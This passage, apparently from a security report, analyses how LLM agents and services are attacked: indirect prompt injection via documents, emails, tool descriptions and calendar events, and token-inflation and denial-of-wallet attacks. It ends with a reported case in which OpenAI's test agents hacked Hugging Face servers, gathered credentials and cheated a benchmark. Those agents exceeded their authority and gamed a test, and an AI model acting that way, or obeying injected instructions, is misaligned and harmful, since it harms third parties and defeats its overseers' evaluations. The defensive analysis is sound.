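2. The application puts this information into the model's context.
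3. The model selects a tool and writes the inputs, such as an order number.
4. The client sends the call to the server.
5. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the client passes to the model.

The model only produces text, which the client turns into a tool call. The protocol is designed for models to select tools automatically. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

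### What MCP authorization verifies

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, makes authorization optional. Its rules cover servers that clients reach over the web, while a server that runs as a program on the user's computer gets its credentials from its environment.

The web version builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access without giving it a password. When a client contacts a protected server without permission, the server directs it to the authorization server. After the user approves the request there, the authorization server issues an access token, which the client includes in every later request.

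The MCP server must check that a token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, so a token meant for one service does not work at another. The server must not forward the token to other services. It can also limit a token to certain scopes, such as reading files, and refuse a call that needs a scope the token lacks.

These checks establish what the token permits, but not whether the user wanted this particular call or whose words led the model to make it. If the manager of the furniture shop has approved access to email, a call to send a message looks the same to the server whether the manager asked for it or the model followed instructions in a stranger's document.

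Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, for an MCP server that relays requests to another company's service and uses one fixed identity for all its clients. An attacker with a stolen authorization code could get a token without the user's consent, so the server must ask the user to approve each newly registered client. That rule protects the step where the user grants access, but indirect prompt injection happens after the user has properly granted it.

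### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy introduced the term in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named a file in the system directory that held the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

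Hardy concluded that a name and the permission to use it should be passed together. The user would pass the compiler a capability, an unforgeable reference that includes the right to write to the file. A user with no right to change the billing records would have no such reference to pass.

Suppose a furniture shop's manager asks an agent to summarise a complaint letter that a stranger uploaded through the shop's website. The agent works with the manager's permissions, which include reading customer records and sending email. The letter contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an outside address, and the agent's model follows it.

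| Step | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The manager logs in and approves the agent's access | The manager's identity and consent | Correct |
| The client requests the letter | Whether the token is valid, meant for this server and good for reading files | Correct |
| The server returns the letter over an encrypted connection | The server's identity, and whether anyone altered the letter on the way | Correct |
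| The model outputs a request for the customer list | Nothing | No check |
| The client requests the list | Whether the token permits reading customer records | Correct, since the manager may read them |
| The client sends the list by email | Whether the token permits sending email | Correct, since the manager may send email |

Each check is correct about the party it covers, but none covers the letter's author, who chose two of the agent's actions despite having no account or permissions.

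The outsider controls more here than in Hardy's case. The compiler's user supplied only a file name, and the developers knew exactly where the compiler used it, so they could have added a check there. The letter's author supplies whole steps for the agent to take, and the instruction can appear anywhere in the text and in any wording.

The tool server may also be a confused deputy in the older sense. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, points out that a server uses its own credentials on behalf of many callers. If a caller presents the number of a shopping basket, the server must check that the basket belongs to that caller. The llama.cpp server described earlier, which let one client load another's saved conversation, lacked this sort of check. Programmers know how to add one, but the complaint letter would still work, because the manager is entitled to everything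 the agent requests.

### Why a model has no enforcement point

Every trust boundary that Zhou and colleagues list has an enforcement point, where software can block what should not cross, except the one between trusted instructions and untrusted text in the model's context. Chat applications mark where each speaker's text begins, but the model processes these marks as tokens in the same sequence. Training can make a model more likely to follow text after one mark than after another. This changes the probability that an injected instruction succeeds, whereas a permission check refuses every request of a given kind.

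In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares this with SQL injection, a familiar weakness in websites. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025. An attacker types part of a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname. If the website pastes that text into a larger command, the database may execute the attacker's part.

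The remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the user's input, such as a surname, separately, so the database treats the input as data whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent of the blank because it only predicts the next token from all the preceding ones. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of this kind, and he calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

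He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can do the worst that the agent's tools allow, and to limit those tools with ordinary software instead of relying on the model. A company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion, that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the shop's agent could not read the customer list while the complaint letter was in its context, because the letter's author could not read it either.

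David C's "never" may be too strong, because he argues from how current models work, and a different design might keep instructions and data in separate channels throughout the computation. His argument still explains why a better-worded warning in the system prompt cannot give the same assurance as a parameterised query.

Forough and colleagues argue that agents differ from ordinary cloud services, even though both use the same kinds of servers, credentials and connections, because data can redirect an agent's planning, whereas developers fix an ordinary service's logic in code and keep it separate from the data. The older defenses still matter for agents, but they protect connections and machines more than the choice of the next action.

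### EchoLeak stage by stage

The EchoLeak exploit of 2025 (CVE-2025-32711) showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial assistant that works with a company's emails and documents, had this weakness. According to Forough and colleagues, a single malicious email could make Copilot silently send out sensitive data without any user interaction.

The following table divides such an attack into stages. The stages are a general reconstruction, and the properties beside them are an interpretation.

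| Stage | What happens | Property affected |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | An outsider sends an employee an email | None, since outsiders may send email |
| Retrieval | The assistant puts the email into its context | None, since reading email is its job |
| Redirection | The model follows the instructions in the email | Integrity, in the broad sense that a system works as intended |
| Access | The assistant uses data that the employee may read | None if the employee's permissions decide; authorization if the sender's do |
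| Disclosure | The data reaches the attacker | Confidentiality |

The result is clearly a breach of confidentiality under ITU's definition. But an investigator who recorded only that result might look for a stolen password or a badly protected file, and the attack requires neither. Authenticating the sender would not have prevented the breach, because an email from a correctly identified outsider can contain the same instructions.

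A company could interrupt an attack like this by keeping outside email out of the context when the assistant works with internal documents, or by blocking the route by which data leaves. Letting people refuse tool calls, as the MCP designers advise, helps only if the application treats the transfer as an action that needs approval, so it doesn't stop an attack that needs no user interaction.

### Misleading tool descriptions

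An agent reads the email and the complaint letter through a tool, but an attacker can also use the text that introduces the tool. Kim and colleagues define tool poisoning as putting malicious instructions into a tool's name or description, or malicious code into the tool itself. For example, the description of a parcel-tracking tool could include an instruction to put the customer's home address in every search, although the courier needs only the parcel number. The description enters the context before the model chooses a tool, so it can influence the model even if the agent never calls that tool.

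A description can also change after a user has approved the tool. The MCP specification lets a server's list of tools change and recommends that the server notify clients that have asked for updates. Authentication confirms that the new description comes from the same server, but it does not protect users if the server's operator has become dishonest.

Whether an altered tool description violates integrity depends on who altered it. An intruder who edits it on the server violates integrity under ITU's definition, because the change is unauthorized. An operator is entitled to edit its own tool's description, so a malicious edit violates only the broader requirement that the system work as intended. A client could store a hash of the description the user approved and ask for approval again if the description changes. Like signing model files, this detects later changes but not a tool that was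 malicious from the start.

A tool's description may also simply be false. MCP servers can attach annotations to a tool, such as a hint that it only reads data. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains that a client may use this hint to skip asking the user for confirmation. An untrusted server could label a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, the project reports, most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

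The same post describes an MCP demonstration in which the attack did not depend on a false tool description. Researchers put malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. An MCP calendar server returned the event to an agent that also had a tool for running code on the user's computer, and the instructions directed the agent to use that tool. The combination would be dangerous even if the calendar server reported the event accurately and the code tool worked as described.

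The project explains such cases with what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data if an attacker controls any of the untrusted content. The danger of an email search tool therefore depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. Users often combine tools from several servers, and a server that checks only its own token cannot assess the combination.

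### Recognising bad instructions and limiting their effects

Many defenses try to get a model to recognise injected instructions. Developers train models to prioritise the system prompt over the user's text and the user's text over tool results, mark outside content with delimiters, or use another model to detect injections. Zhou and colleagues call these defenses in-band because they depend on a model processing the attacker's text.

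Such defenses often do well against a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defense works and keeps changing the text until it gets through. Zhou and colleagues summarise two sets of adaptive tests. In one, Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defenses they tested against indirect prompt injection, with success rates above 50% against each. In the other, Nasr and colleagues used automated searches and human testers to bypass all twelve defenses they tested against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the twelve, although the original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported rates near zero.

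These rates are for determined attackers who know the defense, and a casual attacker would probably do worse. An in-band defense may still be worth having because it raises the number of attempts an attacker needs. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their text, and that the failed tool calls along the way can alert a company that monitors them. But the tests show that a low success rate against old attacks is weak evidence of how a defense will handle new ones. Only five of the 20 defenses of model behaviour in the review by Zhou and colleagues came with a full adaptive evaluation.

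Structural defenses instead limit what can happen if the model follows the wrong instruction. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted content but cannot choose tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and how the agent may use it.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to summarise the complaint and email the summary to a colleague named Priya. The program would have three steps:

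1. Fetch the letter.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise it.
3. Send the summary to Priya.

The letter's hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model. It cannot add a step that fetches the customer list, and it cannot change the recipient, because the program took Priya's name from the manager's request. It can still corrupt the summary, for example by causing the quarantined model to report that the customer has accepted a refund. The program would then run correctly and still send Priya a false statement.

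Progent leaves the planning to the agent and restricts its tool calls with fine-grained permission policies. For instance, a shop could allow emails only to its own staff, and software would then block a message to an outside address even if a malicious letter had persuaded the agent to send it. The protection depends on how strict the policy is. If the shop allows all outside addresses because staff sometimes need to email suppliers, the attack works again.

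Zhou and colleagues point out that developers can add both systems to a commercial model without the provider's help, and that the guarantees do not depend on the model resisting the injection. A fault in the interpreter or the policy could still undermine the guarantees, but engineers can inspect and test the interpreter and policy more thoroughly than they can test a model's responses to all possible inputs.

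Strict separation makes an agent less flexible. It rules out tasks whose next step depends on untrusted content, because the planning model has to write the program before anyone reads that content. The model can plan to summarise a letter, but it cannot plan to carry out whatever instructions a supplier's email contains. Nor can it plan to follow a repair guide on an unfamiliar website, or to find a fault by trying the fix given in each error message. These open-ended tasks are among the main reasons to use an agent instead of an ordinary program.

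An application can ask the user to approve the steps that separation would forbid, but the MCP project reports that developers of autonomous agents see these confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, which confine a program to part of a machine. A sandbox limits damage to the computer. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which more than 75% of hostile shell commands ran successfully on agents without one. But a sandboxed agent can still send out data it is allowed to read, unless the sandbox also restricts outgoing connections.

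### Whether agents need new security properties

Several researchers have proposed security properties specifically for agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies, keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability as fundamental, and adds properties for goals, stored knowledge, authority, trust, oversight and physical safety. The table applies three of them to two versions of the complaint letter, one that makes the agent email the customer list to an outsider and one that only makes it report falsely that the customer has accepted a refund.

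| Property | What it requires | Customer list sent | False summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal integrity | The agent pursues its authorized objective and no attacker redirects it | Violated | Violated |
| Action and authorization integrity | Actions comply with delegated authority and security policies | Depends on what the manager delegated | Not violated |
| Interaction and trust integrity | The agent interprets text according to its source and that source's authority | Violated | Violated |

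The entry is "depends" because the token granted more than the manager asked for. The token let the agent read records and send email, so the agent stayed within its authority under the token's terms, but in ordinary language the manager had delegated only a summary. If the software had recorded that narrower permission, a conventional authorization check would have refused the other calls. This is an old problem, authorization failure, in a new place, and Baek and colleagues say that indirect prompt injection may lead to an authorization violation.

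Checking each call separately may not be enough, even with narrower permissions. The manager might ask the agent to look up a customer and email a supplier in the same session, which requires both permissions. Baek and colleagues warn that individually permitted operations can combine into a sequence that is not permitted. The shop would then need a rule about where customer data may go, as well as rules about who may read it and who may send email. Security engineers have long called this information flow control, and CaMeL's record of where data came from is a version of it.

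The agent had permission to write a summary, so authorization does not explain the false one. The broad definition of integrity covers it, since the system did not work as intended. Goal integrity specifies that the intention must be that of the person who authorized the objective. This improves on NIST's "intended objectives", which does not specify whose intention counts, but it refines integrity rather than identifying a separate kind of loss. Goal integrity also resembles the contextual security that Kim and colleagues propose.

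Interaction and trust integrity is the category closest to being new. ITU's definition of authentication already includes confirming where data comes from, and the shop's file server could confirm that the letter came from the website's upload form. But once the letter joins the manager's request in the context, nothing forces the model to treat the two differently. The older categories have no term for keeping a text labeled with its source while a program interprets it.

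This requirement has a precedent in Microsoft Office, which by default blocks macros in files from the internet. Macros are small programs in a document that can run when someone opens it. They are stored separately from the text, so a user can still read the document with its macros disabled. An instruction to a language model, however, is part of the text, so a label identifying the text's source cannot disable it. Software outside the model can still use the label to restrict what the agent does after reading the text.

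## Availability and the cost of serving

The hidden instruction in the complaint letter can cost the furniture shop money even if the agent leaks nothing and reports accurately, by making the agent do far more work than the task needs. Both ITU and NIST define availability by whether authorized users can reach a service in time. By that standard the service is still available, since the manager gets a correct summary, perhaps a minute late.

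### Why one request costs more than another

The number of requests is a poor measure of a model provider's workload because the work varies from one request to another. A bank, by contrast, can plan its database capacity by counting balance lookups, since each lookup takes about the same work.

Long documents require more computation before the answer begins, and each token of the answer requires another run of the model. A reasoning model may generate a hundred hidden tokens for one question and many thousands for another.

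Tool use multiplies these costs. Suppose the context starts at 2,000 tokens and each tool call adds 500. One model call processes 2,000 input tokens, but ten calls in a row process 42,500 in total, because the application resends the whole growing context each time. A prefix cache avoids much of the repeated work, but the server must still process the new tokens and generate the model's outputs.

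### From sponge examples to endless answers

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned this variation into an attack. A sponge example is an input that makes a model use as much time or energy as possible without being longer than an ordinary input. One method exploits the tokenizer. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but a single typing error turns it into seven. A 16-character string with a slash after each letter becomes 16 tokens. The researchers also found short inputs that made translation models produce very long outputs.

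The researchers found sponge examples by repeatedly combining the inputs that had taken the most time or energy. On language models, these examples often increased time and energy use by a factor of about 30. On image classifiers, which do nearly the same computation for every picture, energy use rose by only 1% to 3%. Inputs of 50 characters increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from one millisecond to as much as six seconds.

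Early attacks that exploited the variation in how much computation different inputs require targeted models that were small by today's standards, but later attacks exploit the same variation. Engorgio prompts, for example, suppress the token that ends a model's answer, so the model keeps writing until it reaches its length limit. That limit caps the damage from each request, and a user who sees pages of irrelevant text will probably notice.

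Who bears the cost of an attack depends on how the service charges. When Shumailov and colleagues wrote, providers could set a price per query based on average costs, so the provider lost money on an unusually expensive query. With billing by the token, an attacker who uses their own account pays for the endless answer. The attack becomes denial of wallet when somebody else's account pays, for example when a stranger questions the shop's public assistant.

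### Decoy problems for reasoning models

An attacker may not need to contact the assistant to waste its computation. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an indirect prompt injection attack that puts decoy problems into web pages and other content that an application retrieves. A reasoning model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question. The attacker intends to leave that answer unchanged.

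Decoy problems that are easier for people can make a model reason for longer. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that puzzles with many small, checkable steps lead a model to find errors, go back and try again. Most of their tests used Markov decision processes, which are problems about choosing the best actions when outcomes depend partly on chance. They automatically searched for variants that prolonged the reasoning, and added a pretext for solving the decoy, such as inserting one word, that would barely affect the answer.

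Zhou and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 18 times on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, and 46 times on SQuAD, which asks about short passages. These figures measure the increase in reasoning tokens, not in waiting time. The current version of *OverThink* still reports 46 times for SQuAD. For FreshQA, it reports 13 times in the main test of OpenAI's o1 and up to 27.7 times for GPT-5 with a decoy tailored to the page. The figure of 18 now appears only in a test of how well decoys transfer between models.

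The main results for o1 show why the multiples differ so much.

| Questions | Normal reasoning tokens | With a decoy | Multiple | Tokens added | Accuracy without and with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 6,580 | 91%, 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 7,280 | 100%, 100% |

The decoy added about 7,000 tokens in both tests. The multiple for SQuAD is larger mainly because its questions normally need little reasoning. The number of added tokens is more useful than the multiple for estimating a bill.

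Decoys sometimes reduced other models' accuracy more than o1's. With the strongest tailored decoy, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on FreshQA fell from 90% to 80%, and some of its answers included material from the decoy. Newer models are not necessarily more resistant. Both GPT-5 and the older o3-mini normally used about 560 reasoning tokens on FreshQA, but with a decoy GPT-5 used about 3,600 and o3-mini about 2,200.

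Kumar and colleagues also put decoys into skill files, which contain reusable instructions for coding agents. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 4.3 in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7 in the open-source agent OpenCode. The resulting programs passed all their tests, so a developer who checked only the finished code would have found nothing wrong.

Three detectors of harmful or injected prompts did not flag the decoys, which contain no forbidden requests. Paraphrasing the retrieved text before the reasoning model saw it worked better. It reduced reasoning from about six times the normal amount to half the normal amount for a general-purpose decoy, and to 1.5 times for a tailored one. However, accuracy was 50% and 40% respectively, compared with 60% without an attack. Kumar and colleagues call the common defences largely ineffective, which understates how much paraphrasing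 reduced the reasoning. The main drawback of paraphrasing is that it may also remove information needed for the answer.

For a robot, delay can matter more than the cost of serving. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text in a robot's surroundings that slows the model controlling it. Text that seemed to demand careful reasoning worked more reliably than arbitrary text. A robot that decides too late misses a time-critical operation, which is a loss of availability even in ITU's sense.

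### Tool loops

A limit on the length of each response does not limit how many responses an agent produces. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built malicious MCP servers that exploit this. The server withholds a tool's correct result until the agent has made a series of calls, each containing a long, useless list. It presents these calls as steps in a normal procedure.

In one test, Meta's Llama 3.3 went from an average of 260 output tokens per task to 81,830. It still completed 96.2% of the tasks, compared with 98.1% when using the honest servers. A Mistral model had the largest increase, 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The researchers capped each response at 16,384 tokens, but five responses at the cap total 81,920.

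These multiples come from a simulated agent doing tasks that should have taken a single tool call. A long programming job would normally use many more tokens, so the same number of wasted tokens would be a smaller multiple of its normal use.

*MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, recommends quotas for each session and user, time limits on tools, and monitoring for repetitive calls. Unlike a limit on each response, a quota for the whole task would contain the malicious server's loop.

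### When one tenant delays another

Long answers used to hold up other users because servers waited for every request in a batch to finish before starting the next batch. Modern servers use continuous batching, which admits a waiting request as soon as any running one finishes. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that prolongs outputs on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were malicious, other users' first tokens arrived only about 3% to 5.7% later.

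The delays become much worse when the server runs out of memory for the keys and values of its running requests. If the next request in the queue needs more memory than is free, it waits. Under vLLM's default settings, every request behind it waits too, including small ones that would fit. If the running requests outgrow the memory, the server interrupts one and later has to restore or recompute that request's work.

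Wang and colleagues designed an attack that fills this memory with long answers and then keeps it near the limit with shorter ones. The attacker estimates how full the memory is from the time between tokens in the answers they receive, so timing leaks information between tenants here too. The average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds with one model and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds with another. At the prices the researchers assumed, the attacker's tokens cost less than a dollar per run.

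They conclude that attacks which only prolong outputs are largely ineffective against modern servers, but their results suggest that this is too broad. In the main experiment, an older attack that did not take the state of the memory into account still raised the second model's average wait to 10.55 seconds. Long answers take up memory, so enough of them can fill it without careful timing.

The experiments used vLLM's default settings, with no limit on how much memory each customer could occupy. Setting such a limit, capping output length, or letting small requests pass blocked ones would weaken the attack. Spreading the model over eight GPUs neutralised it, but the provider has to pay for the extra hardware.

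### What ten times the output costs

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 100,000 requests a month and produces 500 output tokens for each, including hidden reasoning. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The input charge in the table is an assumption and stays the same because only the outputs grow.

| | Normal month | Ten times the output |
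|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Output tokens | 50 million | 500 million |
| Output charge | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Input charge | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $3,500 | $26,000 |

The total rises about 7.4-fold even though the number of requests does not change, so an operator that monitors only request volume would notice nothing unusual that month.

Zhou and colleagues point out that whoever pays for a request also pays for its wasted output, and that this may be the developer rather than the attacker. The next table shows who bears that cost in four common arrangements. Its entries are inferences from how each arrangement works.

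| Arrangement | Who pays for the extra work | What users notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subscription | The company that sells the subscription | Little, unless they reach a usage limit |
| Metered billing | The account holder, here the shop | Perhaps slower answers |
| Metered billing with a spending cap | The shop, up to the cap | No service once the shop reaches the cap |
| Automatic scaling, which rents more machines as the load grows | Whoever rents the machines | Little, because added capacity keeps the service fast |

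A spending cap can turn a cost attack back into an outage. Suppose the shop sets its cap at $7,000, twice its normal bill. If an attack raises the cost of every request from 3.5 cents to 26 cents, the shop reaches the cap after about 27,000 requests, or eight days, and the assistant stops answering for the other 22 days of the month. Raising the cost of only about 16% of requests by the same amount is enough to use up the cap by the end of the month.

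Capping the resources each request can use limits an outage to the requests that exceed the cap. Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring the resources that ordinary inputs use and stopping any request that exceeds a threshold, so that a sponge example produces only an error message. This works well when the attacker sends the request. If the attacker instead plants a decoy on a courier's tracking page, the error message goes to every honest customer whose question makes the assistant read that page.

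The application could instead set the reasoning budget from the customer's question alone, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, so that whoever wrote the courier's page could not raise it. But the model might use the whole budget on the decoy and return nothing, and the shop would still pay for the tokens. If the shop could identify the page, removing it from the context would protect both the budget and the answer.

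### Three meanings of "availability"

Researchers use "availability" to mean that a service responds in time, that it does so at an acceptable cost, or that its answers are useful. These conditions can fail separately. ITU's definition covers only timely response, the goal set by Zhou and colleagues covers timely response and cost, and the availability attacks that Barreno and colleagues described make the answers useless.

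| Incident | Responds in time | Bearable cost | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker fills a shared server's memory | No | Yes, for the other tenants | Yes, but late |
| A decoy inflates a metered bill | Usually | No | Usually |
| The shop reaches its spending cap | No | Yes, because spending stops | No answers |
| Poisoned training data makes most answers wrong | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row overlaps with integrity. Suppose an attacker poisons the shop's assistant so that it gives the wrong delivery date for most orders. The assistant still replies promptly and at the usual price, but it does not work as intended. Shumailov and colleagues note that some might see poisoning that reduces a model's accuracy as an attack on availability. On this view, a system nobody can rely on is effectively unavailable.

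That reasoning leaves no clear boundary between integrity and availability. One wrong delivery date is an integrity failure, and neither definition sets how many would amount to an availability failure. It is clearer to record the wrong answers as a loss of integrity and to record a loss of availability only if the shop takes the assistant offline. Security researchers have long had a separate word for this condition, Parker's "utility".

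Calling every poisoning attack an availability attack causes further confusion, because poisoning can make a model use more computation while leaving its answers useful. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) tampered with training to make a model use more energy and time on every input. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) describes the loss of accuracy as unnoticeable. *CODE* (2026) applied the idea to retrieval, poisoning a collection of documents to make reasoning models overthink without changing the models.

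### Whether cost deserves its own category

The same attack can raise a bill and slow a service, which is a good reason to classify cost under availability. The tool loops of Zhou, Zheng and colleagues multiplied token counts and pushed use of the server's key-value memory to between 35% and 74%, leaving less room for other requests. *MCP-38* has a single entry for resource exhaustion and denial of wallet. An engineer setting quotas gains little from separating the two, because quotas help with both.

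Other remedies conflict. Automatic scaling relieves a slowdown by spending more money, and a spending cap limits that spending by stopping the service. If an incident report classifies an attack only as "availability", the operator can't tell which remedy it needs. The accounts department may also notice a cost attack before the engineers do, so the alert may have to come from them.

High costs alone are not a security incident, since an honest customer with a difficult question may use as many tokens as a decoy does. A category for cost should therefore require that an attacker caused work the payer did not agree to fund. The shop agreed to pay for an answer about a sofa, but not for a stranger's puzzle on the courier's page.

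Existing categories cover only related cases. Howard and Longstaff's "theft of resources" fits someone who uses a stolen key to get answers, but an attacker who writes a decoy gets no use of the computer. A provider that bills for tokens it never produced violates service integrity, even if the shop loses the same amount. With the authorization condition, cost is distinct enough to be its own category, with the budget as the asset. An attack that exhausts a spending cap then belongs under both cost and availability. On a phone that runs its own model, nobody pays by the token, but the same wasted work drains the battery until the phone shuts down, a loss that availability describes well enough.

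## The same incidents classified under different frameworks

An attack that inflates the victim's bill counts as an availability attack in some frameworks and fits no category in others. To show how common such differences are, the table places ten cases under the four categories, NIST's objectives, STRIDE and the six service goals of Zhou and colleagues. The last case, an intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, is new. A dagger marks a placement that a framework or study makes, either for the case itself or for its class of attack. The other placements are inferences from the definitions.

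| Case | Four categories | NIST | STRIDE | Service goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-file theft | Confidentiality | Outside its scope | Information disclosure | Model and application confidentiality |
| Projection-layer extraction | Confidentiality | Privacy† | Information disclosure | Model and application confidentiality† |
| Distillation | No clear fit | No clear fit | No clear fit | Model and application confidentiality† |
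| Cache timing | Confidentiality | Privacy | Information disclosure | Both kinds of confidentiality† |
| Model substitution | Integrity, broadly defined | No clear fit | Spoofing or tampering | Service integrity†, availability and cost† |
| Jailbreak | Integrity, broadly defined† | Misuse† | Tampering† or elevation of privilege† | Behavioural integrity† |
| Resale of stolen keys | Authentication | Outside its scope | Spoofing | No clear fit |
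| EchoLeak | Confidentiality; integrity, broadly defined | Privacy†, integrity† | Elevation of privilege†, information disclosure | User and data confidentiality†, behavioural integrity† |
| OverThink | Availability, if answers slow down | Availability† | Denial of service† | Availability and cost† |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Confidentiality, integrity | Outside its scope | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege | Behavioural integrity, on OpenAI's side only |

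### Where the placements disagree

Some gaps in the NIST column, such as those for the copied weight file and the resold key, exist only because Vassilev and colleagues chose a scope that excludes these incidents.

The jailbreak row is more troubling because two studies apply STRIDE to the same attack and choose different threats. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify it as elevation of privilege. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the attacks described in 932 papers, classifies it as tampering. Its classification depends on what the attack needs to succeed. If harmful text is enough, the attack is a safety bypass, which the paper treats as tampering. If the model has to take an action, such as calling a tool, the attack is hijacking, which the paper treats as elevation of privilege.

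Their rule separates a prompt for forbidden text from an email that makes a chatbot grant administrator rights, while Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put both attacks under one heading. But tampering usually means changing code or data, and a jailbreak changes neither. Each study has broadened a different term to cover the same attack, so anyone who adds up "tampering" incidents from several reports will be counting different things.

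Iyer and colleagues also leave out spoofing and repudiation, reasoning that neither applies to attacks made through a model's input. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes spoofing, the only STRIDE threat that describes a stolen key.

Stolen keys also fit badly into the service goals because people who buy access from a thief may send ordinary requests. Zhou and colleagues count computing capacity, quotas and billing among the assets, but their cost goal requires only that costs stay bounded under hostile inputs. The theft can therefore harm these assets without violating any of the scheme's goals. Removing the reference to inputs from the cost goal would fix this.

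Zhou and colleagues classify distillation under model confidentiality, although a distiller uses only the intended interface and need not learn any of the secrets listed in their definition of that goal. The classification makes sense if a model's abilities also count as secrets, but the definition doesn't include them.

EchoLeak hijacks an assistant in order to steal data, which raises the question of whether an attack should have one label or several. Iyer and colleagues want each attack type in exactly one cell of a grid with four targets and six techniques. Of the 49 types of indirect injection they list, 45 are under hijacking, four are under service disruption and none are under information theft, the most natural place for EchoLeak. Yet when they map public benchmarks onto the same grid, they credit two of them with testing information theft by indirect injection. An attack like EchoLeak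 belongs under both hijacking and information theft, but the one-cell rule allows only one of them to be recorded.

Baek and colleagues allow each threat to an agent to carry several labels, which describe the components it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the properties it violates and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tested it. EchoLeak can then be labeled for both the redirected model and the disclosed data. However, the labels do not record the order of events, and a company trying to interrupt such an attack needs to know that the redirection came before the disclosure.

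### An attacker that was taking a test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. The company had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced to measure their maximum capability. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

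According to that account, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and they copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI writes that no human directed these actions.

The incident is easy to classify by its results. Hugging Face lost the confidentiality of some data and the integrity of some servers, as it would have if the intruders had been people. Classifying it by the attacker's goal is harder. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the property an attacker seeks to violate, and this incident has at least three possible goals. The agents wanted solutions to the benchmark, which suggests an attack on confidentiality. They wanted the solutions so they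 could cheat on a test, which suggests an attack on the integrity of OpenAI's evaluation. OpenAI, which set the task, wanted a measurement and did not intend to attack Hugging Face.

The agents' goals also changed during the incident. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the others. Most already had the correct answers by then, but they continued because they believed the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores. An investigator who classified the incident by goal would reach different conclusions depending on which agent and which day they examined.

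ITU's definition of an attack requires intent, which is hard to establish here. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The extracts that OpenAI published a month later count against Fortune's suggestion. In one, an agent wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

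OpenAI chose the extracts, and a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acts as it does. Still, the question of permission had come up before the agents went further. Carreira's remark may also be true, since an intruder can lack permission without wanting to do damage.

The frameworks have little room for a model that acts without instructions from an attacker. Zhou and colleagues say that a model can be a weapon against its own operator, but none of their six adversaries is such a model. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur outside adversarial use. Auditors face a similar problem when a mutual-fund manager loses money by mistake or steals it, because both leave the same shortfall in the accounts. They record the loss separately from the motive. An incident record could likewise have separate entries for the actor, the task it was given, its authority and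 the result.

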